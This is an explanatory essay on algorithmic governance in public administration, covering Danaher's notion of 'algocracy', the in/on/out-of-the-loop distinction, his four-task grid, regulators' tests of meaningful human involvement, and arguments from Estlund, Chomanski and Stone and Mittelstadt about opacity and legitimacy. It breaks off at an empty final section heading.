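# Human participation in algorithmic governance and how it might be preserved

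## What rule by algorithm means

Algorithmic governance is the use of computer algorithms to make, prepare or enforce decisions that shape how people may act. An algorithm is a list of steps that turns inputs into an output. Public bodies use computer algorithms to gather information about people, sort them into groups and, increasingly, propose what an official should do about each person.

The United States tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), gives an idea of how widely government uses algorithms. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 126 active uses of artificial intelligence there in June 2025, compared with the 10 the agency reported in August 2022. Many were still in development, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the programs that look for fraud or unpaid tax give a case a risk score or recommend an audit, and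 an official then decides whether to go ahead. The agency's voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions with taxpayers in the 2025 filing season. In November 2026 an IRS director described a pilot that goes further. According to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), machine-learning models flag unusual returns, an AI agent prepares the potential fraud case, and a person decides.

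The IRS has reasons to rely more on AI. It cut over a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its chief is now pushing for an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). But a review found hundreds of AI uses at the agency, some of which nobody had yet assessed for risk (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

### Prices, rules and code

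The sociologist A. Aneesh coined the word "algocracy" in the early 2000s to describe office work, not government. For *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, Aneesh interviewed programmers and executives at about 20 firms that did software work across India and the United States. American corporations were cutting layers of middle managers at the time. Aneesh thought bureaucratic control had moved into the software, while some scholars thought it was ending. For example, a program can prevent a bank teller from entering an address in the phone number field, so no supervisor has to forbid or punish it.

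In a 2016 talk published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technologies, the philosopher John Danaher described Aneesh's contrast between markets, bureaucracies and algocracies. Prices steer what people do in a market, rules and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and computer code does so in an algocracy. Suppose a city wants fewer cars in its centre. It can charge for entry, and each driver then decides whether to pay. It can forbid entry, in which case a driver can read the rule, argue that it does not apply to ambulances, or break it and risk a fine. Or it can put up a gate that reads number plates and opens only for those on a list, which leaves the driver with no charge to weigh and nobody to disobey.

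Aneesh concluded from this that coded authority "does not need legitimacy in the Weberian sense". Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy, used "legitimacy" to mean people's acceptance that those who command them have a right to do so. A gate, unlike a rule, works without that acceptance. But Aneesh's claim is about how such power works, so it leaves open Danaher's question of whether anyone ought to have it.

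The three systems rarely occur alone. A tax agency applies rules that say what each person owes, uses fines to put a price on evasion, and uses algorithms to choose whom to examine. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) argues that algorithms themselves combine features of the two older forms, sorting people into categories as a bureaucracy does and continually adjusting to new data as a market does. *Algorithmic governance* (Danaher, Hogan and colleagues, 2017) traces a long history of making government machine-like and holds that the new systems differ from the old mainly in degree, through their speed, scale and reach. The contrast is therefore most useful for asking what directs behavior in a given system.

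### Danaher's definition, and three cases

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher adopted the word "algocracy" for politics. He uses it to mean a governance system in which algorithms collect, collate and organise the data on which people usually base decisions, and help to process and pass on that data. The algorithms thereby structure and constrain how people inside the system interact with one another, with the data, and with the public affected by the decisions.

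A system can meet the definition without being fully automated. People may supervise it or make every final decision, and the algorithms may be part of an ordinary bureaucracy that otherwise works as before. The definition does not describe machines that seize control of a government and run it for their own ends. The term is also neutral, like "democracy", and Danaher thinks such systems can have real merits.

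This is wider than Aneesh's idea. The teller's form makes a wrong entry impossible, whereas an auditor could in principle ignore a risk score and pick files at random. The score arranges the material the auditor works from. The wider idea covers most of what modern governments do with algorithms, but its boundary is unclear. In the talk that IEET published, Danaher called the underlying notion of governance "wishy-washy". Three cases show how much of a problem the unclear boundary is.

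A tax agency that uses a model to pick whom to audit fits the definition, and Danaher uses this example himself. It still fits when an official makes the final decision, as at the IRS. The official decides about the returns the model selects, but quite possibly no one ever considers the returns it ranks low. In that case, the model's ranking determines the outcome without a human decision.

Credit scoring is also a form of algocracy. The talk on IEET's site lists refusal of a loan by a credit-scoring algorithm as an everyday case of living in an algocratic system. The score shapes what borrowers can do and what the loan officer can offer, even when the arithmetic is quite simple; the National Law Review classes credit scoring among "basic rule-based technologies". Farrell and Fourcade trace the effects of scoring in the United States, where lenders until the 1970s openly used sex, race or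 neighbourhood to judge who was creditworthy. They refused loans to whole districts, mostly poor and Black, an ugly practice that anyone could see on a map and organise against. Once the law forbade such categories, lenders turned to individual scores, which people found harder to contest and to organise against. Most lenders, however, are private firms whose refusals are not orders from the state, so a credit score raises Danaher's question about public authority only when a public body relies on it.

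A spreadsheet that an official uses to add up figures is not rule by algorithm. It organises data, so it meets the first half of the definition, but it fails the second. The official chose the figures, knows what the total means, could get the same total with a pencil, and remains free to decide what, if anything, to do about it. If the office changes the formula to rank applicants for housing and then works down the ranking, the same software becomes an instance of rule by algorithm. The classification depends on the program's role in the decision, however simple the program is.

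Regulators in California ran into the same difficulty when they wrote rules for businesses. A draft from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024), exempted calculators and spreadsheets only if they did not make, replace or "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The draft would have covered spreadsheet formulas that determine which employees to dismiss, which was its own example, and a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor. The final rules of July 2025 are narrower and cover computation that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025). A rule like California's would probably not cover an audit model whose recommendations an official really does examine, but the model would still be an algocratic system by Danaher's test, because it shapes what the official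 gets to decide about.

### Rules that nobody wrote

The gate, the teller's form and the ranking formula each follow a rule that one person wrote and another could read. Danaher and colleagues call algorithms of this kind top-down. A top-down audit program might flag every return that claims travel costs above a fifth of income. Even if the rule is poor, somebody chose it, and an official can tell the taxpayer exactly which line of the return triggered it.

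Danaher worries more about data mining, the search for useful patterns in large bodies of data. The patterns may describe the past, such as which accounts show signs of fraud, or predict the future, such as which offenders will reoffend. People can tell the program what pattern to look for or let it find patterns for itself.

Machine learning is now the usual way of doing the second of these. The programmers supply many past cases, such as old tax returns and the auditors' findings, and a procedure for learning from them. In a common form of the technique, the program computes a score for a return, compares it with the known result, adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. The result is a long array of numbers, none of them chosen by a person, that turns any new return into a score. The score may depend on combinations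 of details that no auditor thought of, which is why the method is useful and also why there may be no rule to show the taxpayer.

People still choose the past cases used to train the model, what it predicts, and the score at which an audit begins. The supply of cases also depends on people. IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts will mean fewer audits, which may leave too little data to train reliable models.

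### Hiddenness and opacity

Danaher separates two complaints about such systems that are often confused, hiddenness and opacity. Hiddenness is the concern that someone gathers and uses information about people covertly, without their consent. This threatens privacy and control over personal information, which the law had already begun to address by 2016. In 2014, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years. A system is opaque when people cannot access or cannot follow the reasoning behind its results.

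Hidden data collection and opaque decision-making can occur separately. A police force that secretly collected phone records and stopped everybody who had called a certain number would be using hidden data and a rule that anyone could understand. A tax agency might tell everyone what data it holds, obtain their consent, and run that data through a model that no one can understand. Privacy law would help against the police force but do little about the tax agency.

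Opacity has three main sources, and they call for different cures.

One source of obscurity is secrecy about methods, which differs from hiddenness, the concealment of data gathering. Companies protect their programs as trade secrets, and agencies fear that people who know how a system works will game it. Of the 126 AI uses that GAO counted at the IRS, 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research. GAO also found tools for building criminal cases that were missing from the agency's internal list, so some of the obscurity came from bad record-keeping. Legislators could undo much of this if they wanted to, although Danaher warns against underestimating the commercial and governmental interests that would resist.

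People may also be unable to follow a program because they lack technical skill. A taxpayer, an official or a judge may not understand a program that is open to inspection and clear to a programmer. Education helps, and so does an expert who can explain it. But Danaher notes that when specialists call a model interpretable, they often mean interpretable to other specialists. He thinks this is not good enough for political purposes, because the people under the system's authority have to be able to follow it.

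The remaining source is the nature of the model itself. Even an expert with full access to some machine-learned systems could not explain their decisions, because the array of numbers does not reduce to reasons that a person could state. Farrell and Fourcade observe that even the designers are often mystified by their own systems. They mention lenders' models that judge a borrower partly by the average battery level of the borrower's phone. Even if a lender disclosed this, a refused borrower would have very little basis for challenging the decision. Danaher adds that teams build each new program on top of older code and connect it to other programs, so the result depends on how they all interact. Someone with enough patience might work out those interactions, but few citizens would have the time.

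### What would make such rule legitimate

Danaher uses "legitimacy" to mean the property that a coercive public decision process must have to rightfully exercise authority over people. Unlike legitimacy in Weber's sense, it doesn't depend on whether people accept the process. Philosophers disagree about what makes a process legitimate, and Danaher sorts their answers into three camps.

Pure instrumentalists judge the legitimacy of a decision process only by its results, such as how much it reduces crime or raises well-being. Danaher objects that a pure instrumentalist might have to approve of subjecting witnesses to cruel or inhumane treatment to gather evidence, if doing so led to more accurate verdicts.

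Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal result in advance, so they judge a process by whether the people it affects can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher objects by imagining a process that treats everyone with respect and gives them a meaningful part, but clearly leads to a decision with bad consequences. A pure proceduralist might have to call that process legitimate, which seems no better.

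The third view, which Danaher holds, judges a process by both its instrumental virtues (how good its results are) and its procedural virtues (how well it treats people, whatever the results).

The counterexamples appeal to intuition, and an instrumentalist can reply that the witness's suffering is itself a bad outcome that also counts. Danaher anticipates this reply and uses it to support the mixed view. He says the line between outcomes and procedures is fuzzy, and the mixed view does not need to decide which side the witness's treatment falls on, since it matters either way. He also doubts that any pure instrumentalists exist. The counterexamples may therefore do less to refute actual opponents than to show that nearly everyone already cares about both outcomes and procedures.

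*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, calling ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". It treats the power to get things done as separate from legitimacy, whereas the mixed view counts good results as part of legitimacy. But on both accounts, neither consideration can substitute for the other.

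A drawback of the mixed view is that it requires weighing results against procedure. An opaque audit model that catches more tax evaders than any human team could gains legitimacy from its results, but loses some because the people it selects cannot examine why it selected them. On a purely instrumental view, that opacity would not in itself count against the model, so Danaher's argument that opaque algorithms undermine legitimacy depends on procedure mattering in its own right.

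## What counts as taking part in a decision

On Danaher's mixed view, a public process gains legitimacy partly by letting people contribute to it. But nearly everyone contributes something. A taxpayer who fills in a return contributes to the decision whether to audit it, and so does a voter who helped elect the legislators who wrote the tax code. Legitimacy plausibly requires a stronger form of participation, in which a person's part in a decision can change its outcome or the rules behind it.

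Three groups might take part in a decision. Citizens in general have a claim to a say in the rules, since the agency acts in their name. Officials apply the rules to cases. The people a decision affects have the most at stake and often know facts that nobody else does. One person can belong to all three groups, as a tax auditor who also pays tax does, but a system can still give power to one group and shut out another.

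### Having a part and having power

Whoever sets a program's aims has the most power, because the aims determine what the program looks for in every later case. A tax agency whose model looks for the largest unpaid sums will audit different people from one whose model looks for the most likely errors. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a program that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone reports a concern to its hotline. The county said it had sought the community's input, including at six meetings about the project. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) reviewed the official documents and found that the "community" consisted of people such as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and a family court judge. The families whom the program would score do not appear as participants. In separate research, affected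 families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of maltreatment, which is an objection to the program's premise. The official documents contain no record of anyone considering it. Documents can be incomplete, and some of those families may have attended a meeting, but nothing suggests that they could have changed the program's purpose.

Supplying information is the most common way to take part in a decision, and the weakest. The information may well change the result, but the person who supplies it does not choose how it is weighed. In a 2015 post on IEET's site, Danaher describes a program at the Massachusetts registry of motor vehicles that compared the photographs in the registry's database. When two faces looked too similar, it automatically sent letters revoking both drivers' licences. Each driver had supplied the decisive evidence by sitting for a photograph, but had no say in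 what followed. The critic Evgeny Morozov, whom Danaher quotes, calls citizens in this position "information machines".

People deliberate when they exchange reasons before somebody decides. This gives them power only if the reasons might move whoever is deciding. Detroit's police got facial recognition under a 2017 contract on which neither the public nor the city council had a say. By 2020 opponents were testifying at council hearings, where the organiser Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract. Losing a vote doesn't prove that one had no part in it, since somebody has to lose. Pandey and Saxena have better evidence, which is that the council never took up Petty's point. One councillor justified the vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool,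 which answers a different question. (Oakland, by contrast, requires its council to consider an outside commission's advice before it approves any surveillance technology.)

A person with full authority to decide a case sometimes does no more than click a button. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a manager whose software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as decisions by software alone, even though a person made each one. The manager kept the authority to decide every application but used it only for some, so of two people applying for the same job, one could be judged by the manager and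 the other by the software.

A reviewer examines what a program has proposed and can change it. This power is narrower than making the decision from scratch, because the proposal frames the question, and reviewers can lose it in practice without anyone formally removing it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes Polish job centres where clerks could override an algorithm that profiled unemployed people. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change. The clerks feared punishment for mistakes and rarely overrode the algorithm.

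Contesting a decision starts with the person affected, usually after the decision has been made. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making) uses "human involvement" for people's role while a decision is being made and "human intervention" for the review that someone can request afterwards. A successful challenge can reverse one result, but it normally leaves the rule in place for everyone else. The person also needs grounds for the challenge, and the borrower scored on phone battery levels would lack them even if the reviewer had full power to reverse the refusal.

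People asked for their consent can stop something if they are really able to refuse, but they have no power to propose an alternative. If an agency pays a benefit only to claimants who tick a box agreeing to automated assessment, a claimant with no other income consents on paper but has no power to refuse. Consultation can also be mistaken for consent. Pandey and Saxena argue that once an agency has held its meetings, it can truthfully say it consulted the community, and that the system then looks like something the community agreed to.

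### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually sort systems more simply, by the human's role. Danaher took three terms for this from the debate about military drones. With a human in the loop, a weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can choose targets and fire by itself, but a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, it chooses targets and fires with nobody watching or able to override it.

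In 2016 Danaher applied the scheme to tax enforcement. When officials are in the loop, the software selects people to audit only when an official asks it to. When they are on the loop, it constantly sorts through data and issues recommendations, court summonses or even arrest warrants by itself, and officials choose whether to follow them. When they are out of the loop, the machines do everything.

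This example is hard to classify. If officers arrest nobody until they have decided to act on a warrant, a person must act before the system takes effect, so the "on" case looks very like an "in" case. In the later talk on IEET's site, Danaher extends "in the loop" to systems that need a human to program them, which includes every system. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on British data protection law, is stricter. It does not count merely designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because that happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person.

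Danaher himself objects that a single label for the whole process hides the different ways people can relate to the machine at each stage of a decision. The IRS, for example, has a human in the loop for the returns that a model flags, but quite possibly not for those it ranks low. The labels also leave out whether the person could judge the output. Someone in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess a system that humans cannot interpret.

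### Danaher's grid

Danaher borrowed a method from the philosopher Christian List, who maps a political idea by working out all its possible versions. Suppose two people vote between A and B. They can cast their votes in four ways, and a voting rule has to assign A or B to each of the four, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Some are silly, like always choosing A, or always doing the opposite of what the first voter wants. With ten voters there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. List then narrows them down by setting conditions that any democratic rule ought to meet.

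Danaher's "logical space of algocracy" maps the ways of dividing a decision between people and machines. It has four tasks. Sensing is collecting data from the world. Processing is organising the data into useful patterns and combining them with goals or plans. Acting is carrying out the plans, and learning is using the results to adjust the earlier stages. For each task, Danaher gives a number to the relation between people and algorithms:

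1. Humans do the task alone.
2. Humans and an algorithm share it.
3. An algorithm does it and humans supervise.
4. An algorithm does it alone.

Four numbers in brackets, one for each task in order, then describe a system. A process with no algorithms is [1,1,1,1], and a process with no people is [4,4,4,4]. Since each of the four tasks can take any of four values, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible systems for any one kind of decision. Danaher suggests also marking each task as interpretable or not, which gives eight options per task and 8⁴ = 4,096 systems. That count is somewhat high, because a task that humans do alone has no algorithm to interpret. Counting human-only tasks as a single option leaves seven options per task and 7⁴ = 2,401 systems. However, human experts can't always explain their decisions either, so the distinction could apply to human-only tasks too.

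Danaher uses a tax agency to illustrate the four tasks. Suppose such an agency starts with no algorithms and automates in two steps.

| Task | [1,1,1,1] | [3,4,2,1] | [4,4,3,4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Clerks collect returns and chase missing papers | Software gathers returns and bank records, and clerks can correct them | Software gathers the records and nobody checks them |
| Processing | Inspectors choose whom to audit | A model chooses | A model chooses |
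| Acting | Auditors examine the books and set the bill | Software handles the simple items and auditors the rest | Software sets the bill, and an official can stop it |
| Learning | Senior staff study the year's audits and revise the criteria | Senior staff still do this | The model retrains itself on the results |

Inspectors lose the most in the first step, because they no longer choose whom to audit. Taxpayers also lose something, because nobody at the agency can now tell them "I picked your return because of this line". Clerks give up the routine work of collection but can still correct bad data, such as a misplaced comma that makes a small sum look like fraud (an example from the Dutch authority). Auditors still deal with the taxpayer and settle the harder parts of the bill. Senior staff lose very little, because they still decide what lessons to draw from last year's audits and can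 have the model changed.

After the second step, clerks no longer correct the data and auditors no longer investigate. The auditors instead watch bills go out and stop any that look wrong. Taxpayers can no longer explain an odd year to a person before the bill arrives. The biggest loss is probably in the last digit. After a bad year, senior staff at the [3,4,2,1] agency can decide to audit fewer small shopkeepers, whereas nobody at the [4,4,3,4] agency makes that decision at any point in the cycle. Under the older scheme, the [4,4,3,4] agency would simply count as having a human on the loop.

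It matters which digits rise. In the 2015 post, Danaher worries much more about [1,3,1,3] than about [3,1,3,1]. In the first, the algorithm takes over analysis and learning, which are the main thinking parts. In the second, it takes over "drudge work". Danaher later hoped that one use of the codes would be to measure how algocratic a system is, but adding up the digits can't do that, because both codes total eight. His ranking is also open to dispute. Acting, which a [3,1,3,1] system automates, is the stage at which the state sends the summons or revokes the licence, and the person affected may want a human to do the work that an official finds tedious.

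Danaher had doubts about the grid from the start and called the method "relatively crude". The tasks overlap, and "shared" covers many arrangements. In the tax example, a 2 for acting could mean that the software does the arithmetic while the auditor exercises judgment, or that the auditor types in whatever the software proposes. Danaher also realised afterwards that the grid reflects a particular worry about participation and comprehension, so a code doesn't directly measure biased data or bad results. The grid is therefore only one possible logical space of algocracy.

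The legal scholar Karen Yeung proposed a different scheme, which Danaher (2019) summarises in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*. Yeung distinguishes eight kinds of system by asking whether the algorithm is fixed or adapts, whether it reacts to violations or tries to pre-empt them, and whether it enforces its standards automatically or only recommends enforcement. An agency that bills people after a false return and one that freezes accounts on a forecast of fraud could have the same code on Danaher's grid, but Yeung's scheme separates them because the first reacts to a violation and the second tries to pre-empt one.

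The grid also records who does a task but not whether citizens set its aim, which may be its most serious gap where participation is concerned. Two agencies could both be coded [3,4,2,1] even if one uses its model to pursue priorities a legislature debated in public and the other uses its model to pursue a target a contractor found convenient. An agency coded [1,1,1,1] could belong to a dictatorship. In Allegheny, the staff who screened calls had real power over the score's effects. According to an analysis that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in which reports the county pursued, and the staff reduced it to 9%. The families had no comparable power over the program's purpose, and the program's grid code would not show that.

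### A working test

In Britain and the European Union, special data protection rules apply to significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, which has pushed regulators towards a practical test of such involvement. The test in the British guidance is whether a person can influence the outcome before it takes effect, has the authority to alter it, understands the system's logic and limits, and considers the relevant data. This test applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The Dutch document sets no minimum time for assessment, but treats intervention as less meaningful the less time assessors have. Assessors are also expected to overrule the algorithm when necessary, not merely to have permission to do so.

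Together these suggest a working test. A person participates meaningfully in a decision if they have the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and sometimes do change it. All the conditions have to hold. In one of the Dutch examples, a manager gets an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and sees immediately that it concerns the wrong person. The manager has the information but has never been told how to make changes in the system, so the error stays.

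"Sometimes do" is the easiest condition to measure and also the easiest to misread. The Dutch authority suggests counting how often assessors reject the algorithm's output, as a starting point for further investigation. If they never reject it, they may be approving everything without looking, or the algorithm may have been right every time. To help tell these apart, the authority also suggests that the agency slip in outputs it knows to be wrong and see whether the assessors catch them. A high rejection rate isn't proof of good judgment either, since people can overrule a sound result out of prejudice.

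Both regulators wrote mainly about people inside organisations. The last condition needs adjusting for everyone else, because someone who contests a tax bill may do it once in a lifetime. A sensible test is whether people who contest such bills sometimes win. For citizens, the test is whether public objections have ever led the authority to change or drop a system, and whether people could object before the authority had committed itself, which people in Detroit could not do.

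## Danaher's argument that opaque algorithms undermine legitimacy

Danaher modelled his argument about algorithms on the political philosopher David Estlund's argument against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know better than others what a government ought to do. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), Estlund set out to show what is wrong with epistocracy while accepting that some people are wiser than others. Danaher thinks that part of Estlund's objection also applies to algorithms, perhaps with more force.

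### Rule by those who know

As Danaher restates it, the case for epistocracy runs like this:

1. Some results of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on reaching the better ones.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at telling which results those are.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the power.
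4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable few hold the power.

Defenders of democracy have often attacked the first premise by denying that political questions have right answers. Estlund thinks this is a weak objection. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he uses "truth" in a minimal sense: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Anyone who rejects even that will find it hard to say that rule by experts is wrong.

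Estlund also grants the second premise. People who believe in moral equality think that everyone deserves equal regard, and perhaps that everyone is capable of virtue, but they needn't think that everyone is equally good at judging policy questions such as pensions.

Estlund rejects the third premise and calls the step from knowing to ruling the "expert/boss fallacy". To an expert who claims power on the basis of being right, he replies, "what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so a would-be ruler needs some other justification, and being right isn't one.

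In the 1993 essay, Estlund traced the problem to an unstated premise, that people who lack political knowledge can recognise those who have it. Expertise is sometimes easy to recognise. If one mechanic gets a car running and another fails, the owner can tell who is better without knowing anything about engines, because everyone agrees that a car ought to run. In politics, people disagree about what counts as success. One politician may be very good at raising taxes and another at cutting them, but people can't tell from their records which of them knows what taxes ought to be. They can't tell from education and experience either, since equally educated and experienced people disagree.

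Estlund holds that power over people requires a justification they could accept. He therefore needs only the claim that reasonable people can disagree about who is wise, not the stronger claim that nobody can ever identify a wise ruler. An objection from someone who thinks their own race should rule the others does not count, but objections from what Estlund calls "qualified" points of view count even when they are mistaken. For example, even if the pope knew God's will and atheists were wrong about something important, it wouldn't follow that a government may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

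### From experts to algorithms

Estlund had in mind a stable class of people with generally superior judgment. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, points out that a group's superior judgment might cover only one kind of question, last only a short time, or depend on its members working together. On this broader view, a system becomes epistocratic when it gives some group power because of what the group knows. A tax agency that lets a model choose whom to audit, because the model finds more evasion than inspectors do, favours the model for a similar reason.

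Danaher also shifts the objection. He takes from Estlund the requirement that a procedure be justifiable to people by reasons they can access and comprehend, and he reads it as a requirement that the workings of the procedure not be opaque to them. Human experts can fail this test. A veteran inspector may have a nose for fraud that she can't put into words. Or she may be able to state her reasons, but only in terms that few taxpayers could follow. Or her success may have causes that nobody has identified, including her. Danaher thinks that algorithms are even more likely to fail the test. His own argument is short:

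1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Therefore, that reliance threatens the legitimacy of decision procedures.

Danaher describes a threat to legitimacy and doesn't condemn every public use of an algorithm. He is worried about a gradual process. An agency adopts a simple program because it is quick and accurate. The results are good, so the agency relies on it more and connects it to other programs. Each version is harder to follow than the last, and the public stops understanding how the agency works without anyone having decided that it should.

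Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse to illustrate what he fears could happen to public decisions. People used to stock warehouses in ways that anybody could follow, with books in one place and appliances in another. In some of its large warehouses, Amazon instead uses a "chaotic storage algorithm". Every item gets a barcode and goes wherever there is shelf space, so a kettle may sit between a novel and a box of nappies. This wastes less and moves stock faster. But when an order comes in, a worker has to follow a route that the software plots, because no human could keep track of where everything is. The workers know what the system is for and roughly how it works, but they still can't find their way around without it.

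The warehouse illustrates dependence better than opacity. A worker who asks why the kettle is next to the novel can get a complete answer, that there was room, but can't remember enough to do the job without the system. A taxpayer facing an audit model, by contrast, may be able to fill in a return without the model but unable to find out why it picked that return.

Danaher's change of emphasis also makes his argument more demanding than Estlund's. An audit model can be like the mechanic. If everyone agrees that it should recover unpaid tax, people who can't follow the model can still see that it recovers more. Estlund's question about recognising the knowers returns only when people disagree about the aim, for instance about whether to pursue many small errors or a few large frauds. The model's record then shows only that it is good at what its owners wanted. For Danaher, a taxpayer who can't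 examine the model's grounds has a complaint even when everyone agrees on the aim and the model achieves it. His argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that comprehension matters in itself.

### Two doubts that Danaher answers

Danaher argues that it isn't enough for taxpayers to know that the software identifies those most likely to be evading tax, in the way that the warehouse workers know that theirs saves space. Because citizens are moral equals, he says, an authority that coerces them has to let them scrutinise and challenge the factors that lead the system to its results, and being told that the results are usually good does not let them do that. He adds that they don't need an extremely fine-grained understanding, but he doesn't say exactly how much they do need, which leaves the first premise rather hard to apply.

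Danaher allows that governments could, in principle, insist on algorithms that people can follow. But secrecy, machine learning and the complex connections between programs make this difficult, and he thought in 2016 that making a model easier to interpret tended to involve trade-offs.

The other objection is that the real rulers, and so the real threat, may be the people behind the software rather than the algorithms. Managers and engineers designed the warehouse system to suit their own aims, and officials who commission an audit model do the same. Danaher replies that the system may outgrow its makers' understanding, in which case they don't fully control it either. If they do understand and control it, a small group of experts holds power because of what it knows, which is the epistocracy that Estlund objected to.

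The second reply is weaker than it looks, because programmers who carry out a policy chosen by a legislature that can dismiss them have much less power than Estlund's ruling experts. Whether a team of programmers is an epistocracy depends on how much of the policy it decides.

### How much people have to understand

Danaher's first premise is that legitimate procedures "must" allow participation and comprehension. Taken literally, this makes any incomprehensible procedure illegitimate, however good its results. That is hard to reconcile with his mixed view, on which good results also contribute to legitimacy.

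In 2022 the philosopher Bartek Chomanski proposed a weaker premise, that a lack of comprehensibility and informed participation is a reason to presume a decision less legitimate. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, as understanding does, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to justify doing so. This premise fits Danaher's talk of a threat better than a literal reading of "must" does.

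Estlund's model of a procedure with authority, the jury trial, supports the weakening. Within limits, a jailer has a duty to hold someone convicted in a properly conducted trial, even if the jury got it wrong, because the procedure tends to get things right and people with very different outlooks can accept that it does. But juries in Britain and the United States normally give no reasons. A convicted defendant may never learn how the jurors weighed a witness's story, or whether one of them simply disliked his appearance.

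The defendant does learn the charge, see the evidence, and get a chance to answer it before the verdict. This may be roughly the middle level of understanding that Danaher wanted, since the defendant can examine and dispute the factors without seeing the reasoning that combined them. A taxpayer selected for audit by an unexplained score sees neither the factors nor the reasoning, although an audit is a much smaller matter than a conviction, and the taxpayer can usually dispute the resulting bill.

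Chomanski's weaker premise is still demanding for governments, because he doesn't think it is enough for a system to be comprehensible in principle. He imagines a city, Springfield, whose charter requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council announces a meeting widely and lets anyone attend, but holds it in a place reachable only by helicopter. This complies with the charter's wording but makes taking part too expensive for most residents. Chomanski thinks this would be wrong even if all the residents were equally rich.

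Learning to understand an algorithm is a bit like paying for the helicopter. A government can publish its code and truthfully say that anyone may study it, but understanding it takes years of training. Most citizens have little reason to start, since one person's informed vote is very unlikely to change anything. Those with the most at stake may also be the least able to get the training. If Springfield's meeting were about relief for the poor, almost none of the people affected could get there. The same may be true of software that scores benefit claims or decides who waits for trial in jail.

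Chomanski's case doesn't quite show that every citizen has to make the trip. If the residents could send someone they trusted to argue for them and report back, the location would matter less. Similarly, a claimant might rely on a lawyer, a charity or a journalist to examine a model. Danaher would see this as another form of dependence on experts. However, Estlund objects to experts ruling people, which is different from people choosing experts to speak for them.

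### Understanding and authorisation

Even a fully transparent system can lack legitimacy if the wrong people control it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that writers on automated decisions keep addressing other questions instead of legitimacy. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who holds power, how the holder uses it, and for what purpose. Fairness, accuracy and transparency concern how someone uses power, not why that person is entitled to it.

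Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is hopeless with money. Someone else might invest the friend's savings far better, carefully and honestly, and still have no right to take control of them. They think much of the literature on algorithms wrongly treats a system as legitimate because it is fair and accurate. They also warn against relying on public acceptance of a system, partly because people stop questioning things they use every day.

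Automation often brings in new people, which raises the question of who holds power. Stone and Mittelstadt mention COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk posed by defendants. When courts began to use it, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over whether people went to jail before trial, a power that had belonged to the state. Nobody had authorised the company to hold that power in the way the law authorises a judge, and publishing all of the program's code would not have changed that.

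Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to supply the missing authority. Consent mostly fails where the stakes are high, because people can't agree to a system they don't know about or can't understand, and a defendant has no other court to go to. Public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's approach, which Estlund's also draws on, requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. It works best for basic rights, but it can't determine how many harmless people a court should detain to avoid releasing one dangerous one, since reasonable people weigh those errors differently. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and within what limits. Citizens would not have to settle technical details, just as parliaments already decide what insurers may do without setting anyone's premium. Real democracies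 fall well short of equal influence, so a system authorised this way gains only partial legitimacy.

This exposes a gap in the half of Danaher's argument that concerns comprehension. A tax agency could satisfy every demand for explanation while a contractor quietly decided which errors to look for. The half that concerns participation comes closer to the question of who rules. If people have had a real part in choosing what the software is for, they have helped to authorise it. But they still need to understand it, because voters who can't find out what a model does can't tell whether it has stayed within the limits they set.

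### Duties that software cannot owe

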